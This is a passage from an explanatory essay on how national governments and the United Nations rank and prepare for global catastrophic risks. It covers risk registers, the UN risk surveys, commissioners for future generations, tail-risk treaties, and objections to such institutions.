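The register puts extreme risks at a disadvantage partly because its top band for deaths starts so low. Its pandemic scenario, with about 840,000 deaths, gets the same score for deaths as an accident that killed 1,001 people would. The short assessment period also lowers the likelihood scores of rare disasters. Suppose a disaster that would kill a million people in Britain has a 1 percent chance of happening in a century. Its chance over five years is about 0.05 percent, so it scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A flood with a 30 percent chance of killing ten people in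 those five years scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact. Multiplying the two scores would put the flood first, by 10 to 5, although the expected number of deaths over the five years is 500 from the disaster and 3 from the flood.

Long-term risks are even harder to include. If a decision made now could cause a catastrophe in 2060, the chance of that catastrophe in the next five years is zero. British officials have partly recognised the problem. They lengthened the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, and in 2025 they published a separate analysis of slow-moving "chronic" risks.

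Even a high ranking on the register doesn't ensure the right preparation. Pandemic influenza was near the top for years before Covid-19. The 2017 edition allowed for as many as 750,000 deaths from influenza, but only about 100 from any other new infectious disease. The public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had paid attention to pandemics for over a decade, but focusing on a single scenario had narrowed their preparations.

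### An American law with a longer view

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its yearly defence bill. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency, FEMA, to obtain expert estimates of the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next thirty years. They must report to Congress within a year and then every ten years, and must also plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe and test the plan in an exercise.

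Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published the first assessment in October 2024, about ten months late. They covered asteroids and comets, very large volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. They judged that the risk from asteroids, comets and volcanoes was steady, but that the other four risks had grown and would probably keep growing over the next decade. They also thought AI could make some of the other risks worse. The evidence was much better for impacts and eruptions, which leave craters and ash layers that scientists can date, than for nuclear war or AI.

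The thirty-year period corrects one fault of the British register, and naming the risks in law means officials can't quietly drop the subject. But a ten-year interval, though sensible for volcanoes, is far too long for AI. The Act also set aside no money to reduce the risks. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to compile a separate national risk register to guide spending, but limited it to threats to the country's infrastructure.

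### What the United Nations asked

The United Nations has tried to compare risks for the whole world. Its first *Global Risk Report* came out in July 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. The data came from an online survey that had closed fourteen months earlier. The United Nations (2024) received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from 136 countries. Most of the discarded responses were too incomplete to use. Only 83 respondents represented governments, and most of the others were risk experts or members of campaign groups and charities. About 46 percent of respondents came from Europe and North America and 7 percent from Central and Southern Asia, where about a quarter of humanity lives.

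Respondents considered 28 risks, which researchers and UN officials had chosen from more than 100. They rated each risk from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and on how severe the harm would be. The survey team combined the two ratings into an importance score, evidently by multiplying them, since the top score was 37.2 and the two ratings can't add up to more than 14.

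Multiplying such ratings pushes rare catastrophes down the list, much as the British bands do. Someone who thinks an asteroid strike is extremely unlikely (1) and extremely severe (7) gives it a score of 7. If the same person rates pollution 6 for both, it scores 36. The scale cannot show that one event is a million times less likely than another, or would kill a million times as many people. Space-based events, a category that combines asteroids with solar storms, ranked last with a score of 23.4.

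For preparedness, each respondent rated five risks chosen at random, so each risk received roughly 200 ratings. Respondents rated how able international institutions were to spot the risk early, make it less likely and limit the damage, again from 1 to 7. The average was 4.7 for spotting risks early and 4.1 for each of the other two.

The UN then picked eleven "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered both important and poorly prepared for. These are misinformation, cybersecurity breakdown, harm from AI and other new technologies, concentration of power through technology, new pandemics, biological risks, mass movement of people, shortages of natural resources, loss of biodiversity, natural hazards and large-scale pollution. Nuclear weapons, war and climate change are not on the list. Some of the differences in scores were narrow.

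| Risk | Importance | Preparedness | Among the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 | 4.8 | No |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Biological risks | 32.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.2 | No |
| AI and other new technologies | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Space-based events | 23.4 | 3.6 | No |

War scored slightly higher than biological risks for importance and the same for preparedness, but only biological risks made the list, perhaps because of rounding. Weapons of mass destruction missed the list by about a tenth of a point on preparedness. Each risk received so few ratings that a different 200 people might well have reversed the result, so a government shouldn't treat the list as a reason to spend less on preventing nuclear war.

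The preparedness scores also reflect which risks people have heard about. Respondents thought institutions were least ready for space-based events, but governments have agreed in advance how they will respond to a threatening asteroid. Rhodes and Kemp also found that scientists covered asteroid detection reasonably well. They were more worried about very large volcanic eruptions, which they expect about once in 17,000 years, than about asteroid impacts of global consequence, which they expect once in several hundred thousand years. No global organisation has a mandate to manage the risk of very large eruptions, and the UN survey included it only as one of many natural hazards.

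### A map of links between risks

For each of their five risks, survey respondents also named the other risk most likely to cause it, one that would make it worse and one that would follow from it. In the UN's map of these links, geopolitical tension had the most connections, and its link with large-scale war was the strongest.

The map is a useful summary of informed opinion about how dangers spread, but a link that few people think of will look weak however dangerous it is. Most people can easily imagine tension leading to war, for example, but far fewer would think of a solar storm that cuts off satellites and confuses a country's warning of a missile attack. In the next survey, respondents identified 705 links, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*. If each link means that one risk leads to another, only 756 are possible among 28 risks (28 ×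 27), so respondents together named nearly all of them. Knowing that almost every risk affects every other gives little help to an official with a limited budget, so most of the map's value lies in its estimates of how strong each link is.

### Promises for the end of 2025

In the first report, Secretary-General António Guterres promised to set up a task team on misinformation at once, to finish procedures for responding to "complex global shocks" by December 2025, and to publish a second report by December 2026.

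He published the second report early, on 15 September 2026. The procedures seem to have fallen behind. At the start of 2026, the United Nations' tracking page *Action 54(a)* listed an internal task team and a short paper mapping existing arrangements as completed steps. It listed consultations with governments as planned for the last quarter of 2025 and showed no finished procedures.

Part of the reason is that governments had given Guterres little authority. In 2021 he proposed an Emergency Platform that would have let him bring together governments, agencies and companies during a major global crisis. In September 2024 governments adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation, but it asked him only to "consider approaches" to such shocks "within existing authorities".

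The second report also shows how much the survey's results follow events. About 1,300 people in 155 countries responded between February and April 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that, in the ranking of how soon each risk would arrive, large-scale war rose 16 places, supply chain collapse rose 12, and biological risks fell 8. The United Nations says that pandemics and biological risks lost more perceived importance than any other risks. They were among the top ten in several regions in 2024 but in none by 2026.

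Nothing suggests that pandemics became less likely in those two years. The UN's respondents were reacting to the news, as the World Economic Forum's had done during Covid-19. The foundation that commissioned Rhodes and Kemp's work seems to have moved in a similar direction. Its 2018 survey of catastrophic risks had a category for pandemics, but *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has no separate topic for them. Its six topics are the stability of the Earth system, catastrophic climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids. The editors may simply vary their topics, and biological weapons could come under weapons of mass destruction.

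Inaction on climate change stayed at the top of the UN's importance ranking even as war dominated the news. A survey every two years can at least show which risks respondents are forgetting. The UN team warned, according to allAfrica, that issues that get less attention often lose funding too. The survey would be more useful for spotting neglected risks if the UN published, next to each change in perceived importance, a measure of whether the danger itself had changed.

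### Officials who speak for future generations

Risk lists inform present governments, but the people with most at stake in a long-term risk may not be born yet. In the Japanese laboratory game, assigning some players to speak for the next generation led groups to choose sustainable options more often. Several parliaments have created such a role, with mixed results.

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament. Once in each term the government gives parliament a report on the long-term future, and the committee replies to it. It also studies new technologies but seldom handles bills. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, who studied the committee in 2020, connect its cooperative mood with its distance from lawmaking. Members of rival parties can agree about the long-term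 future partly because they don't have to vote on it soon. The distance from lawmaking also limits the committee's influence.

A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies, including the Welsh government, to consider the long-term effects of what they do. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them and review their conduct. Public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner can't overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and the government cancelled it in 2019, although a planning inspector had supported it. The First Minister cited cost as well as the environment, so we can't tell how much Howe's opposition affected the decision.

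In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use the Welsh law to challenge a school closure, because its duties were too general for individuals to enforce. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found that the law wasn't producing the intended change across the public sector.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner, retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and give his opinion on bills that would affect future generations. Committees had to give him time to prepare his opinion, so a request for more time late in a session could be enough to stop a bill. Members of the Knesset complained about the cost and about his interference in their work. They did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and they later repealed the law that created the commission.

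Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He could investigate complaints, call on people to stop damaging the environment and take part in court cases. A law that took effect in 2012 merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office and made the advocate for future generations a deputy. The deputy can publish opinions but has to ask the chief ombudsman to take most formal steps.

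The two offices that could obstruct a government lost their powers within about five years, while the committee that mainly discusses has lasted more than thirty. Four cases don't establish a rule, and Hungary's government was reorganising many institutions at the time, with a two-thirds majority that let it rewrite the constitution. But the power to obstruct plausibly made these offices vulnerable, because the politicians whom such an office annoys can usually close it, and the people with the most reason to defend it can't yet vote.

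These offices have dealt mostly with transport, planning, pollution and public services, and none was set up to prevent global catastrophes. Wales has no control over nuclear weapons or foreign policy, so its commissioner could have little effect on global catastrophic risks even with much greater powers. These offices provide better evidence about whether an advocate for the future can survive in politics than about whether one would make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely.

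### The Declaration on Future Generations

Campaigners have long wanted a similar advocate at the United Nations. Rhodes and Kemp describe a failed attempt at the UN's 2012 environmental conference in Rio de Janeiro to create an ombudsman for future generations. The Secretary-General then wrote a non-binding report on the needs of future generations.

In September 2024, governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They promised to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and took note of a proposal for a special envoy, but did not create an office that could hold them to their promise. The declaration is not a treaty, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it.

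The follow-up has consisted mainly of meetings and monitoring. At a February 2026 briefing organised by Germany, Namibia and Guterres's office, officials described a public dashboard that tracks the UN's own tasks under the Pact (IISD, 2026). Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, pointed out that governments are responsible for most of the commitments and announced a one-day event to assess progress. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) says governments will hold a high-level review by September 2028. It describes slow progress on several of the Pact's goals amid a rapid decline in money and political support for international organisations.

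IISD's *Member States Explore Alignment Between UN80, Pact for the Future* reports that the achievements of the Pact Guterres listed at another meeting included the scientific panel on AI, work on measures of progress other than national income, and a forum for countries in debt. These may benefit later generations, but none gives those generations a representative. The 2028 review will at least force governments to return to the subject four years after signing, which is more than they arranged after 2012.

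### Acting on several risks at once

Rhodes and Kemp propose changing what governments do as well as what they discuss. They recommend looking for policies that address several hazards, or the conditions behind them, at once.

Covering many risks together is easiest to justify for preparation. A large asteroid impact, a very large volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could each fill the upper atmosphere with dust or soot, cool the planet and ruin harvests. Rhodes and Kemp note that the severe effects would be very similar, so stored food, backup crops and plans for sharing them would help with all three. Some of these risks are too rare to attract money separately. At one eruption every 17,000 years, the chance in a given century is about 0.6 percent, and an asteroid impact of that kind is much less likely. The superforecasters put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent. A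 government that stored food in case of nuclear war would also get protection against eruptions and asteroids at almost no extra cost.

Monitoring can also serve more than one purpose. The organisation that monitors for secret nuclear tests runs a worldwide network of seismic stations, and Rhodes and Kemp suggest that its data could help scientists watch volcanoes. A single body for military uses of AI might deal with both cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons.

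Their case for acting on shared drivers is less certain. They choose inequality and environmental destruction, mainly because historians have linked both to the collapse of earlier societies. But those societies had no nuclear weapons or gene laboratories, and it is hard to separate the effect of inequality from that of war, drought and disease. Reducing inequality may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would do nothing about asteroids, and nobody has measured how much it would reduce the risk from pandemics or nuclear war.

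Existing agreements that cover many hazards mostly do not extend to catastrophes. The Sendai Framework, which the UN endorsed in 2015, guides governments on reducing disaster risk until 2030, but Rhodes and Kemp find that it concentrates on natural disasters of a familiar size. Coordinating agreements is also difficult. One database lists about 1,300 environmental agreements among several countries, and the UN Environment Programme, which is supposed to coordinate the UN's agreements, has often lacked the resources to do it. A body for all catastrophic risks would face the same problem in more fields.

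### Treaties that tighten when warning signs appear

Rhodes and Kemp also suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", which would quickly increase action if early signs of catastrophic change appeared. The name refers to the tail of a probability curve, where rare, extreme outcomes lie. Governments would agree on something to measure, such as the strength of an ocean current or how fast an ice sheet is shrinking. They would then set a warning level, choose who decides when it has been reached, and write down what each country must do. If the warning came, these duties would begin without further negotiation.

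The main advantage of a tail risk treaty is that governments would bargain before they were in a panic. The procedure for asteroids works partly this way, but a treaty would go further, because an asteroid warning starts planning without obliging any country to launch a mission.

Warnings about rare events are usually false, even when the science is good. Suppose an ocean current has a 2 percent chance of starting to collapse in a given decade. A measurement detects 80 percent of real collapses but also gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the decades when nothing is wrong. In any decade, the chance of a true alarm is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016, and the chance of a false one is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098. Only about one in seven alarms would be real.

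A reliable response could still be worthwhile if it prevented a loss of more than seven times its cost. But governments would probably stop trusting the system after two or three expensive false alarms. The treaty should therefore start with cheap duties, such as more measurements and detailed plans, and require costly ones only if a second, independent sign appears. It should also specify how the duties end if the signs go away.

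Agreeing in advance is easier when nobody knows who will have to contribute, but the parties often do know. The Pandemic Agreement would require participating drug manufacturers to contribute once a pandemic began. Countries with large drug companies already know that they would be giving rather than receiving, which helps explain the deadlock over the agreement's annex. A fossil fuel treaty would face the same problem on a larger scale.

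Warning signs also have to come early enough to act on. Ice sheets and ocean currents change over years or decades, which suits this kind of treaty, but a nuclear crisis can become a war within hours, and an engineered virus may give no sign until people are ill. Rhodes and Kemp therefore think the idea is most promising for environmental risks.

### Too weak, or too strong

Critics of these institutions make two opposite complaints, that they can't change anything and that they could come to control too much.

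The record so far supports the first complaint. The American law requires studies, the UN survey collects opinions, and the Welsh commissioner gives advice. A defender can reply that advice has some force when someone must answer it in public, as Welsh bodies must, and that auditors influence governments this way without giving orders. Stronger powers may also shorten an institution's life, as in Israel. This reply is reasonable for small countries and ordinary decisions, but less convincing for a nuclear power that can publish a polite explanation and carry on as before. Fixed terms, multi-year budgets, and appointment by someone other than the politicians under review would better protect an advocate, but a large enough majority can remove legal protection too, as happened in Hungary.

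Another worry is that nobody elected these officials. A commissioner who claims to speak for people in 2100 can't ask them what they want, and could present almost any opinion as theirs. Experts who decide when a treaty's warning level has been reached raise the same worry. Rhodes and Kemp warn that strict rules on qualifications can favour some groups over others, and that relying on one country for funding can cause political trouble. The UN survey is also unbalanced, since nearly half its respondents came from Europe and North America.

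But elected governments also make decisions for people who never voted for them whenever they build up debts, arsenals or carbon dioxide, so leaving future people unrepresented is not a neutral choice. The usual compromise is to let unelected bodies question, publish and delay, while elected ones make the final decision. A citizens' assembly could also choose the advocate for future people or review their work, so that the job didn't belong only to experts. These arrangements answer most of the objection to unelected advisers, but not to a panel whose finding would automatically impose burdens on millions of people. Elected governments would need a way to override such a panel in public and explain why.

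People who fear a permanent emergency point out that long-term risks never clearly end. A government could use the danger of nuclear war or a pandemic to justify special powers year after year. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every US president since has renewed it. Guterres said his Emergency Platform would operate only for a limited time, but governments declined to create it.

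An expiry date is not enough to limit emergency powers if renewal becomes routine. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger majority of the legislature at each renewal, rising to 80 percent, so that a small minority could end an emergency that had gone on too long. Prevention is also worth separating from emergency powers, because refilling a stockpile, inspecting a laboratory and counting warheads need ordinary laws and steady budgets. A government that claims to need special powers for such work should have to explain why.

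Some philosophers and economists fear that an institution strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could itself become a catastrophe. In a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global catastrophic risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government might last for a very long time because it would have no foreign rivals to expose its failures or shelter its opponents. He put the chance of one emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand more at 5 percent. That number is a personal judgement, but the reasoning is sound. If one authority controlled every response, its mistakes would also affect everyone at once.

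Joint governance doesn't require a single authority, though. Rhodes and Kemp suggest a UN-wide coordinating body mainly for cases where action on one risk could make another worse, and they recommend more foresight rather than a world police force. Governments could give monitoring, decisions and enforcement to different bodies, and keep several independent panels so that one group's errors didn't mislead all of them. This would make concentrated control less likely but would slow action. The delay matters little for a food reserve or a treaty on ice sheets. It could be very harmful for a danger that spreads within days, so governments would have to agree beforehand on a few limited steps that one body could take alone in those cases.
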